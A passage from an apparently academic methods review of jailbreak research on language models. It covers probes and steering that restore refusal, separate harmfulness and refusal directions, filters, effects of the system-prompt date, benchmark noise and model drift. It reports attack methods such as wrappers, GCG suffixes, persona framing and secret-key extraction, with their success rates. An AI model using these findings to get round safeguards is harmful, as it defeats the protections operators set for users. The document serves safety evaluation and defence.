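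The 54.7% includes both the refused conversations and those that succeeded on the first turn (30.5% of the total), where later turns could not affect the outcome. If no first reply was both a refusal and unsafe, about 40% of conversations began with a reply that was neither, and roughly 55% of those succeeded later. The gap to explain is therefore about 48 points.

Difficulty alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 30 of 100 novels are well protected. For these, the chatbot refuses the first message 90% of the time and gives in later 2% of the time. For the other 70, it refuses the first message 3% of the time and gives in later 60% of the time. In both groups, refusing the first message has no effect on whether it gives in later. The chatbot then refuses 29 first messages, and about 6% of those conversations succeed, compared with 58% of the others. The gap arises because most of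 the refusals involve well-protected novels.

The opening messages in the study did differ in this way. Targets refused 12% of those written by the study's human testers and 49% of those from a public benchmark. The success rate after a refusal was at most 19% for every model and language, so differences between models or languages can't explain the whole gap, though differences between requests still could.

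In some experiments, researchers decide which conversations include an earlier refusal and keep the final request the same. In Jordan's study, an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic made some models less compliant but made Opus 5 more compliant. Some of the 48-point gap may therefore be a real effect of refusing, but the conversations that Singhania and colleagues collected can't show how much. Their target models generated replies partly at random, so sending each opening message many times would probably produce both refusals and other replies to the same message. Comparing those conversations would keep differences in the difficulty of the request from contributing to the gap.

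## Changing the model's internal states

Most of the designs so far vary or sort prompts and then compare the replies. Researchers can also record and change an open model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes between the prompt and the reply.

A model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and each layer produces one of these lists, also called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A token's state depends on all the text before it, so the state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

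A *direction* is a pattern of change across these numbers. Researchers usually find one by averaging the states for two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a state, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed. An *intervention* changes states while the model processes a prompt, then lets the computation continue. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, while activation patching replaces part of a state with values recorded on another prompt.

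An internal state can predict the model's reply without affecting it, so the only way to test for an effect is to change the state and see whether the reply changes.

### Predicting success with a probe

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed. Their dataset contained 10,800 attempts, which they describe as 35 attack methods applied to 300 harmful requests, although that would make 10,500. Five open models answered the prompts, and the HarmBench classifier labeled the replies. The probes used the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some probes were linear, meaning they computed a weighted sum of the values in that state, and others were small neural networks. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would have been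 right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

A probe can do this well without detecting anything that makes jailbreaks work. Suppose that prompts with the inspector get the murderer's name 90% of the time, prompts with the postman get it 10% of the time, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only police vocabulary will be right 90% of the time. Attack methods in the real dataset also had very different success rates. On Ministral 8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%.

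Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features. The probes may instead have learned to recognize the nine methods, which would cause the same failure even if all ten worked the same way. Training and testing a probe within a single method would prevent it from relying on differences between methods.

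Researchers sometimes treat a probe as if it measured causes. Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and Jun Sun (2025), in *SoK: A Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security*, correctly define the causal effect of a neuron (one of the numbers in a state) as the change in outcome when a researcher switches it off. Because testing every neuron this way would take too much computation, the paper substitutes the size of the neuron's weight in a linear probe. But a neuron that only reflects a decision made elsewhere in the model can have a large weight, even though switching it off would not change the outcome.

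A measurement can predict whether a jailbreak will succeed without identifying what to change to stop it. In a small experiment on Llama 2 7B, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, estimated how internal features influence each other and compared 30 attack prompts with harmless ones. The more the strongest chains of influence changed, the more likely the attack was to succeed (a correlation of 0.46). But switching off the top three features in each of the four successful attacks never restored refusal.

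They infer that the cause is spread over many features. Four attacks are too few to establish that, since an edit that works half the time would fail on all four about 6% of the time. The correlation is also hard to interpret. Some of the harmless prompts were about unrelated subjects, so a change in the chains could reflect the new topic as well as the jailbreak.

### Steering a model back to refusal

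In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a direction taken from one type of jailbreak could stop another. For each type, they recorded a model's states in a middle layer at the end of the user's message, and averaged the difference between states with and without the jailbreak text. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" at every token while the model processed other prompts. They tested four open models on 20 successful prompts of each type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector.

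Before steering, all the test prompts succeeded. Afterwards, the average success rate was between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Even a vector from meaningless strings of characters stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Since the models generated text without randomness, regression to the mean can't explain the drop.

Ball and colleagues also subtracted a random vector of the same size. This alone lowered jailbreak success to between 57% and 71%, so roughly 30 to 40 points of the drop could come from simply disturbing the model. Some replies after random steering were broken fragments rather than refusals.

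They conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component. They and Kirch and colleagues could both be right, though their findings seem to conflict, because an edit can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did. For example, if the publisher reminded the chatbot of its rule after every message, that might stop spoilers whichever wrapper a reader used, even if some wrappers hadn't worked by making the chatbot lose track of the rule. The jailbreak vectors also include the changes that adding any text to a request causes inside a model. A vector built from harmless text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from those changes.

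Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer a model, shifting its internal states until the probe predicted failure. They chose settings that preserved the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Edits guided by non-linear probes reduced harmful compliance more than those guided by linear ones. But they measured compliance on 100 direct requests rather than jailbreaks, so the result shows that the edit makes models more cautious, not whether it can reverse the effect of a jailbreak wrapper.

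Caution is easy to produce. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's states makes it refuse harmless instructions. Any edit that restores refusal therefore needs a test on harmless requests, preferably with the same wrapper around them. These results for the detective-novel chatbot are invented:

| Edit | Gives away the murderer | Refuses harmless questions |
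|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% |
| Random direction of equal size | 45% | 5% |
| Edit A | 10% | 6% |
| Edit B | 5% | 90% |

Edit A prevents fewer spoilers than edit B but is much better evidence about the jailbreak. After subtracting the effect of a random disturbance, edit A's effect is 35 points rather than 50. A general-knowledge test might miss the problem with edit B, because a model can still answer exam questions while refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

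### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

One explanation proposed in 2024 was that jailbreaks weaken a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues used harmful and harmless questions to find a "harmfulness" direction in the model's internal states, and successful jailbreaks usually reduced the signal along it. But the size of the reduction didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. On one Qwen model, a persona jailbreak that succeeded 97% of the time reduced the signal relatively little. Ball and colleagues called their evidence correlational and suggested that other mechanisms might be involved.

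Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they studied represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. They compared the models' internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which ends with the formatting tokens that a chat program adds. They focused mainly on direct requests where the model's behavior didn't match the harmfulness of the request, such as a harmful instruction that the model accepted.

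Zhao and colleagues found that these accepted harmful instructions resembled other harmful instructions at the first position and other accepted instructions at the second. Harmless instructions that the model refused resembled other harmless instructions at the first position and other refused instructions at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

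Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

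The second result is ambiguous by itself, because the refusal direction might only push the model towards negative words. The corresponding test on harmful instructions is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger signal of harm should do. The two directions therefore have different effects, although the test doesn't establish that the refusal direction represents a decision to refuse. A reader raised this point in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' forum post about the work. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may produce the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

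For some jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. These results only measure internal states, so they don't prove that the drop in the refusal signal caused those jailbreaks to succeed. *HARC* (2026) also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, but reported that jailbreaks suppress both before the reply begins.

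Some of the apparent fall in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues reported in 2024 may have been a fall in refusal. They took their main harmfulness direction from the formatting tokens at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues later found that the model's internal states reflect refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the reductions were smaller on three of the four models, which fits this explanation.

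### A few changes that undo one jailbreak

An average over many jailbreaks can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of internal changes that restores refusal for one successful prompt.

It starts with a direct request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. Since the two differ in length, LOCA stretches or shrinks the direct request by repeating or skipping tokens, so that each token in the jailbreak has a partner. It then patches the jailbreak's states with values from the direct request, one token and one direction at a time. If $h_j$ is the jailbreak's state at a token, $h_o$ its partner's state and $v$ a direction of length 1, the new state is

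$$h_j + \left[(h_o-h_j)\cdot v\right]v.$$

The change affects only the state's component along $v$. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it, such as requests for computer code.

Trying every token with every direction would take too long. LOCA instead estimates how far each change would bring the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply towards those for the direct request. If $D$ measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, the estimated change in $D$ is

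$$\left(\nabla_{h_j}D\cdot v\right)\left((h_o-h_j)\cdot v\right).$$

The first factor is how quickly the gap changes as the state moves along $v$, and the second is how far the patch would move the state. LOCA makes the most promising change, then recalculates all the estimates because one change can alter the effect of the next. It repeats this process up to 20 times.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset.

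| Model | Eligible pairs | Layers where refusal returned | Average changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 tested) | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all tokens and choose all the changes at once. Versions of LOCA with those limitations also did worse, which supports the explanation that LOCA does better because it chooses specific tokens and recalculates after each change.

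In these results, a response counts as a refusal whenever its first token matches that of the original refusal. This measure favors LOCA, whose changes are selected to bring the first token's probabilities closer to the refusal's, while the earlier methods have other objectives. The measure can also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal, since the two already began with the same word in 10% of the eligible Llama pairs across the dataset. For instance, a refusal may start with "I" as a pronoun, and a jailbroken reply with "I" as a Roman numeral.

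Kumar and Ahuja also used the HarmBench classifier to judge full replies for 50 Llama prompts. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other methods at every layer tested. But this result came after all 20 changes, so it doesn't confirm that six to eight changes are enough to prevent a harmful reply.

The experiments also lack a harmless-request control and a random-direction control. A single random direction would be too weak a comparison, because LOCA can choose from 75 million possible changes when a prompt has 600 tokens and the dictionary has 125,000 directions. Some small set of those changes might restore refusal whatever the directions mean. A fairer control would run the same search with a dictionary of random directions. If that restored refusal just as quickly, the labels on the original directions would explain little.

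Kumar and Ahuja's example shows how uncertain the labels for directions are. For a jailbreak that casts the model as software in a special mode, two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse: strengthening a direction associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with writing code. They infer that the jailbreak hid the harm and made the request resemble a programming task. In layer 3, however, the last of five changes strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. They suspect that they misinterpreted this direction.

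### Tracing an internal change back to the words

The second change in layer 11 was at a punctuation mark. The state there can carry information from hundreds of earlier words, so the punctuation itself may not have caused the jailbreak. Editing an internal state can locate a step between prompt and reply, but finding the words that produced that step requires changing the prompt.

*Causal mediation analysis* combines the two. In the first example, adding the inspector to the direct request raised the success rate from 5% to 40%. Suppose the researcher keeps the inspector in the prompt but patches in one internal state from the direct request, and success falls to 15%. Let $Y(a,b)$ be the success rate when $a$ says whether the prompt contains the inspector (1 or 0) and $b$ says which version of the prompt supplies the state. Then

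$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)}_{35\text{ points}}=\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}_{25\text{ points}}+\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{10\text{ points}}.$$

The inspector passage produces 25 points of its effect through that state and 10 through other routes. How much such a result explains depends on which state is replaced. Just before the model chooses its first word, the state at the last token determines that word, so replacing all of it would restore the original first word regardless of what the jailbreak had done. An edit in a late layer is therefore more likely to work but explains less about the jailbreak.

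The passage's length and tone may also have changed the state, so the matched controls from the earlier experiments are still necessary. The researcher can replace the inspector with the postman or the canal passage, keep the requests the same, and record both the state and the success rate. If the canal passage shifts the state as far as the inspector does but the success rate stays near 5%, that shift alone can't explain the inspector's effect.

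As with a component chosen in a pilot study, researchers should measure an edit's effect on requests that they did not use to choose its direction, layer or strength. Keeping the two sets apart can be difficult. Chowdhury and colleagues reserved 258 requests for testing their internal edits, but 230 of them had appeared in their earlier analyses. Testing on new requests doesn't show whether an edit would work in another model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that even retraining on the same data may change which jailbreaks succeed.

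## Repeating the test on other models and later versions

An experiment measures a component's effect on one system, and the language model is only part of that system. A company that offers a chatbot usually adds a system message (or *system prompt*), which the user never sees. It may also run *filters*, separate programs that block some prompts before they reach the model or some replies before they reach the user. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, therefore measures the provider's defenses and the model's safety training together.

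Suppose the publisher adds a filter that deletes nine in ten of the replies that name the murderer. The model names him 20% of the time without the inspector and 60% with the inspector, so readers see the name 2% and 6% of the time. The inspector raises the model's rate by 40 percentage points but the rate readers see by only 4. Another component might not affect the model's willingness to name him but might change the format of the reply so that the filter misses it. Someone who sees only the final replies can't tell whether a component made the model more willing or helped its replies get past the filter.

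### Filters and hidden prompts

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages and sent the same pages to a filter that OpenAI lets developers call directly. The filter flagged 2.4% of the pages, and violence accounted for 81.5% of its flags. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, and its refusals centered on pages about American politicians. A wrapper that gets a request past one of these defenses may therefore not get it past the other.

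The system prompt can change without anyone editing it, because many open models come with a template that inserts the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) reran 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama 3.2 3B when the system prompt's date was April 26, 2026. With that date unchanged, all 786 succeeded again and produced identical replies. With the date set to eight other days between 2024 and 2026, 67.9% to 84.9% succeeded, depending on the date.

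These prompts were all selected because they had worked on one date, so other dates don't necessarily make jailbreaks weaker on average. On ordinary test questions, which Zahran and colleagues had not selected by outcome, changing the date typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong but moved the overall score by only 2.3 points.

The losses differed between types of attack. For one type, the share of prompts that still worked ranged from 58% to 93% depending on the date, and for another from 81% to 93%. A researcher who tests two wrappers on different days could mistake some of that variation for a difference between the wrappers. None of the eleven evaluation packages that Zahran and colleagues checked holds the date constant.

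### Eight systems under the same attacks

In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), first alone and then as rewritten by 11 attacks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Few of the eight systems were close to that average. The average rise was about 21 points for the three smaller ones, so it must have been slightly below zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to direct requests.

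Maple and colleagues offer several explanations that their data can't separate. The models may have recognized the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have missed harmful content in disguised replies. Rewriting harmless requests in the same way, as with the benign twins in the factorial experiment, would help distinguish these explanations.

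The judge's errors make the results still less certain. On a set of 859 labeled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-positive rate, the benchmark's measured rates would have been at least 37.9%, but they were 11% and 19%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of the benchmark's safe replies, so its error rates on the labeled set can't be used to correct the benchmark results.

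Some baselines also rest on very few unsafe replies. Direct requests about violent crime produced three unsafe replies out of 192 (1.56%). The rise to 16.67% under attack is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between categories may be.

The gap was 19.8 points in the benchmark's earlier version, v0.5. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the fall to 7.57 as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

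### Model size and the choice of scale

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, November 2026) compared more models, twelve in all, and its results depend heavily on the unit of measurement. The models whose size is known range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received 400 harmful requests alone and the same 400 inside published jailbreak wrappers.

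Wrapped requests succeeded much more often on small models. In the Qwen2.5 family, their success rate fell from 70.8% on the smallest model to 51.2% on the middle one and 12.6% on the largest. The wrappers added 59.0 percentage points on the smallest model and 10.8 on the largest. These two effects were closer on the log-odds scale, at 2.90 and 2.06, and the shifts for all twelve models ranged from 1.7 to 2.9.

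The two scales disagree because the same log-odds shift produces different percentage-point effects from different starting rates. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4:

| Direct request | With a shift of 2 log-odds units | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 points |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 points |

Wrapping multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by a similar factor across models, but small models start with higher odds. An author who reports only percentage points might therefore wrongly conclude that a wrapper exploits a special weakness of small models. The factor does vary, with log-odds shifts of 1.7 to 2.9 corresponding to multiplying the odds by 5.7 to 18. Percentage points are still the right unit for an operator who wants to know how many more harmful answers a wrapper will produce.

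The lowest starting rates are sensitive to judge errors. A rate of 1.8% is about seven replies out of 400, and Pal calculates that a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% could have flagged all of them by mistake. After correcting for an assumed false-alarm rate of 1% and a judge that catches 90% of successes, the average shift is almost the same for small and large models (2.59 and 2.56), compared with 2.33 and 2.00 before the correction.

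Pal also had one person recheck about 80 replies per model. Agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (which allows for agreement by chance), fell from 0.91 on the most resistant models to 0.71 on the weakest. Across models, kappa had a correlation of −0.96 with the wrapped success rate. A judge with constant accuracy would normally have a higher kappa where successes and failures are more evenly mixed, so this judge probably made more mistakes on the weak models. The kappa values for individual models are rough, because 80 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro would contain only four or five successes.

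The size trend held even with every incoherent reply subtracted from the successes, but size may not be the cause. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through hosting services, with different settings for generating text. The larger models also tended to be newer or better trained for safety. Pal did not run any one model both locally and through a host, which would have shown how much the setup matters.

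The same study routed requests through five cities to test whether the user's apparent location matters. It found no significant effect, but the test was weak. Requests to three of the four models went through a third-party gateway, which may have hidden the city from the companies running the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received requests directly but had usable results from only three cities. Even for the models with results from all five cities, the test could reliably detect only shifts of at least 5 to 8 points in a single city.

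### Which results carry over to another model

Chang and colleagues measured how far jailbreak results carry over between models that are the same in almost every way. They started with 75 small models, three trained separately on each of 25 datasets. They ran the same safety training on each model two separate times, producing 150 safety-trained models. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 models and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

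The correlation between two copies of the same original model was almost perfect, at 0.984. For models from separate runs on the same data, it was 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

This matters for any claim that one wrapper beats another. When one wrapper led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons with that model's twin and in 25.3% of comparisons with a separate run on the same data. The best of 91 wrappers stayed the best in 67% of comparisons with the twin and 27% of comparisons with the separate run. Collecting more replies from the first model would not remove this uncertainty. The figures may differ for large models and for harmful compliance, because these models have only a billion parameters and the measure was non-refusal.

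A model's age doesn't reliably predict its resistance to jailbreaks either. Huang and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models of the same family, but *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found the highest success rate on Gemma 3, the third of four generations. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports that resistance to matched attacks rose from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain.

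In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that drew harmful replies from one model generation also drew them from another. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, which rerunning the attacks on their original model would reveal.

A component's effect can change sign between model families, as Jordan's experiment with refused requests showed. Researchers should therefore report the effect on each model before averaging. Testing more models also doesn't remove the need to test more requests. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), attacks succeeded in 11.3% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.2% on Pixtral Large, but the choice of prompt explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

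### Updates in the middle of an experiment

A provider can change a system while an experiment is running. Suppose the book club wrapper succeeds 40% of the time without the inspector and 50% with him. The researcher tests the wrapper without the inspector on Monday. On Wednesday the provider tightens the filter, which lowers both rates by 15 points. On Friday the researcher tests the wrapper with the inspector and measures 35%. The inspector appears to lower success by 5 points, although he raises it by 10.

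Such changes do happen. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 *endpoints*, the addresses at which companies offer particular models to developers. They sent each endpoint a single letter every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts.

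They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. At that rate, the chance of a change occurring during an experiment on one endpoint is about 3% over two weeks and about 20% over three months. All but three changes affected open-weight models, which hosting companies can compress or reconfigure. None occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. Two companies they contacted declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

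The method can't show what changed or whether the change affected refusals. Dai and colleagues measured refusals directly by repeating their Wikipedia test every two weeks in 2025. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, or two pages. OpenAI had not announced either change.

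With so few pages, chance could produce a jump like the second one. When abortion refusals rose on GPT-4.1 as well, Dai and colleagues sent it several pages 100 times each. The model refused one of the newly refused pages 88 times and never refused an unrelated control page. But it also refused another page 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular tests. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably did increase, but a set of 100 repeats from before the rise would have made the comparison much stronger.

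Neither project tracked jailbreak success, so they show that endpoints and refusals change, but not how much a component's effect changes. A well-known 2023 study of ChatGPT found large differences in behavior over several months, but it is weaker evidence on this point because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, it compared versions that were openly different.

### Keeping the arms comparable

The best protection against updates is to interleave the arms, sending each request with and without the component, in random order, within minutes of each other. In the example, if half of each arm ran before Wednesday and half after, the average rates would be 32.5% and 42.5%, which gives the correct difference of 10 points. Interleaving does not help if the update changes the component's effect, for instance because the new filter detects police vocabulary. The average would then mix two effects, and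 the researcher would need dated logs to separate them.

Pinning a snapshot prevents announced upgrades from switching the model, but the filters, system prompt or hosting software may still change. Downloading an open-weight model and running it locally keeps everything constant, including the date if the researcher sets it, but the result then applies to the model without the provider's defenses. Snapshots can also disappear. MLCommons planned to test ten models but lost two when the hosting company changed its catalog.

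Repeating a set of reference prompts throughout an experiment can reveal whether the model has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can change which token is more likely. A jailbreak researcher could include requests that the model refuses about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in their success rate from 50% to 35% requires about 170 independent replies before the change and 170 after it.

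Testers should log the time, the model version, the settings, any error code and, where possible, the full text that reached the model, including the system prompt. They should also count filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. In Dai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 and DeepSeek sometimes returned an error code instead of a written refusal. If a component reduces error codes but not written refusals, it probably affects the filter. Some filters don't return an error code, so some blocks may still be counted as refusals.

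### Which frontier models the evidence covers

The MLCommons benchmark left out closed models, and Pal's study included only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *AI Security Leaderboard* covered Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in July 2026, and the red-team study covered Claude Fable 5.1. The leaderboard and the red-team study both measured how well whole attacks work.

Evidence about single components comes mostly from smaller or older models. The factorial experiment on persona, scenario and suffix used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the persuasion experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Jordan's test of earlier turns used the models closest to the frontier, which were Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

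## How well published jailbreak papers support their causal claims

Papers that introduce a jailbreak usually report how often it succeeds and then explain why, for instance by saying that the model got absorbed in a role or lost track of the request in a long conversation. A paper can measure success well and still have little evidence for its explanation.

This complaint predates jailbreaks. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized authors who proposed several changes at once, reported a better result and left out the ablations, which led readers to assume that every change was necessary. In one of their examples, researchers had credited a series of improvements in language models to new designs, but a later study traced the gains to better tuning of the models' settings. A design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best once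 every model was tuned equally well.

Jailbreak researchers can mistake the effect of a larger attempt budget or a more lenient judge for the effect of a new wrapper.

### Noise at every stage of an evaluation

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argued in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that evaluations had become so noisy that it was sometimes impossible to compare one attack fairly with another, or one defense with another. They looked for problems in how requests are chosen, how attacks are run, and how replies are generated and judged.

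Commonly used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items. Many papers use just part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 requests, and often don't explain the selection. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues say, without giving a count, that papers rarely report such intervals.

Small implementation details can also change the result. GCG, an attack from 2023, uses a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes it comply. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests, it succeeded on 91% of them if they accounted for this token and 63% if they left it out. A researcher who left it out when rerunning GCG as a baseline would overstate a new attack's advantage over GCG by 28 points.

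They then changed one setting at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, again with 100 requests:

| Version of the same attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reference version | 77% |
| Different chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) | 85% |
| Original filter for impossible inputs | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

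With so few requests, most of these differences could be due to chance. The 30-point drop without a system message and the 28-point effect of the whitespace token are too large for chance to explain.

One study scored about 5.3 million replies with two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and a small model trained on the StrongREJECT criteria. The measured success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models. Because the gap varies between attacks, the choice of judge can affect which attack looks better.

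Beyer and colleagues recommend larger datasets, full documentation of settings, several judges, and several replies per prompt under realistic conditions. They also recommend comparing attacks at equal effort or equal success rate, and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defense. That many replies is enough to expose a judge that fails badly, but in an ablation with five arms it leaves only 20 per arm, too few to detect a 10-point difference in the judge's error rate between arms.

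They also acknowledge arguments against their own position. Small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. Other fields have advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These are good arguments when the goal is to find stronger attacks, since large improvements can be detected despite the noise. They are much weaker as a defense of causal explanations, because the effect of a single component is often small.

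### What reviews of the literature have counted

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper for nine common problems. The most frequent was failing to identify the exact model, which 53 papers (73.6%) did throughout and nine others did in part. None of the 62 discussed the problem. Thirty-four papers extended their findings to untested models without enough evidence.

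Only about half of the 72 papers study the safety or security of language models themselves. The others use models for tasks such as finding software bugs, so these percentages may not hold for jailbreak papers.

To find out how much the exact version of a model matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them to keep it confidential. They then made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each model, using 16 types of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and another in 16.1%. A copy of CodeLlama 7B compressed to 4 bits by one distributor revealed it in 15.5% of attempts, and a 4-bit copy from another distributor in 58.2%. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" or "CodeLlama 7B", readers can't tell which snapshot or copy it tested.

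Refusal-word judges were common in prominent jailbreak papers. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed the judges in 37 papers that were highly cited or had appeared at leading venues. Their table lists a refusal-word judge for fewer than half of the papers, usually alongside another judge, although they write that most of the papers relied on keywords.

They also rescored ten attacks with a checklist of the specific content a harmful answer to each request would need. The best attack averaged about 30%, although some of the ten had reported success rates above 90%. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because a checklist score is the average share of items that the replies cover. If every reply to an attack covered 30% of the items, the attack would score 30%, but a lenient judge might count every reply as a success.

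Neither review counted how many papers repeat their runs, report confidence intervals or match attempt budgets.

### Attempts to reproduce published attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents read 30 jailbreak papers and wrote working versions of the attacks, using the original code for 22 of them. The researchers ran each version under settings as close as possible to the original paper's. Success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above, with a typical gap of 5.7 points in either direction.

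The average looks better than it would in a neutral replication because Fang and colleagues tried to correct only the versions that scored too low. If a version fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, an agent tried to repair it, and the researchers kept the repaired version if it scored at least as high. They also used each paper's own definition of success and, where feasible, its own judge, so an attack that owed its published rate to a lenient judge could pass as easily as any other. The results suggest that most of the published rates are repeatable under their original rules, but they don't show why the attacks work.

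Maple and colleagues had less success reproducing published figures while building the MLCommons benchmark. In some cases they failed even after trying many documented configurations of each attack and keeping those with the highest success rates. They don't say how many.

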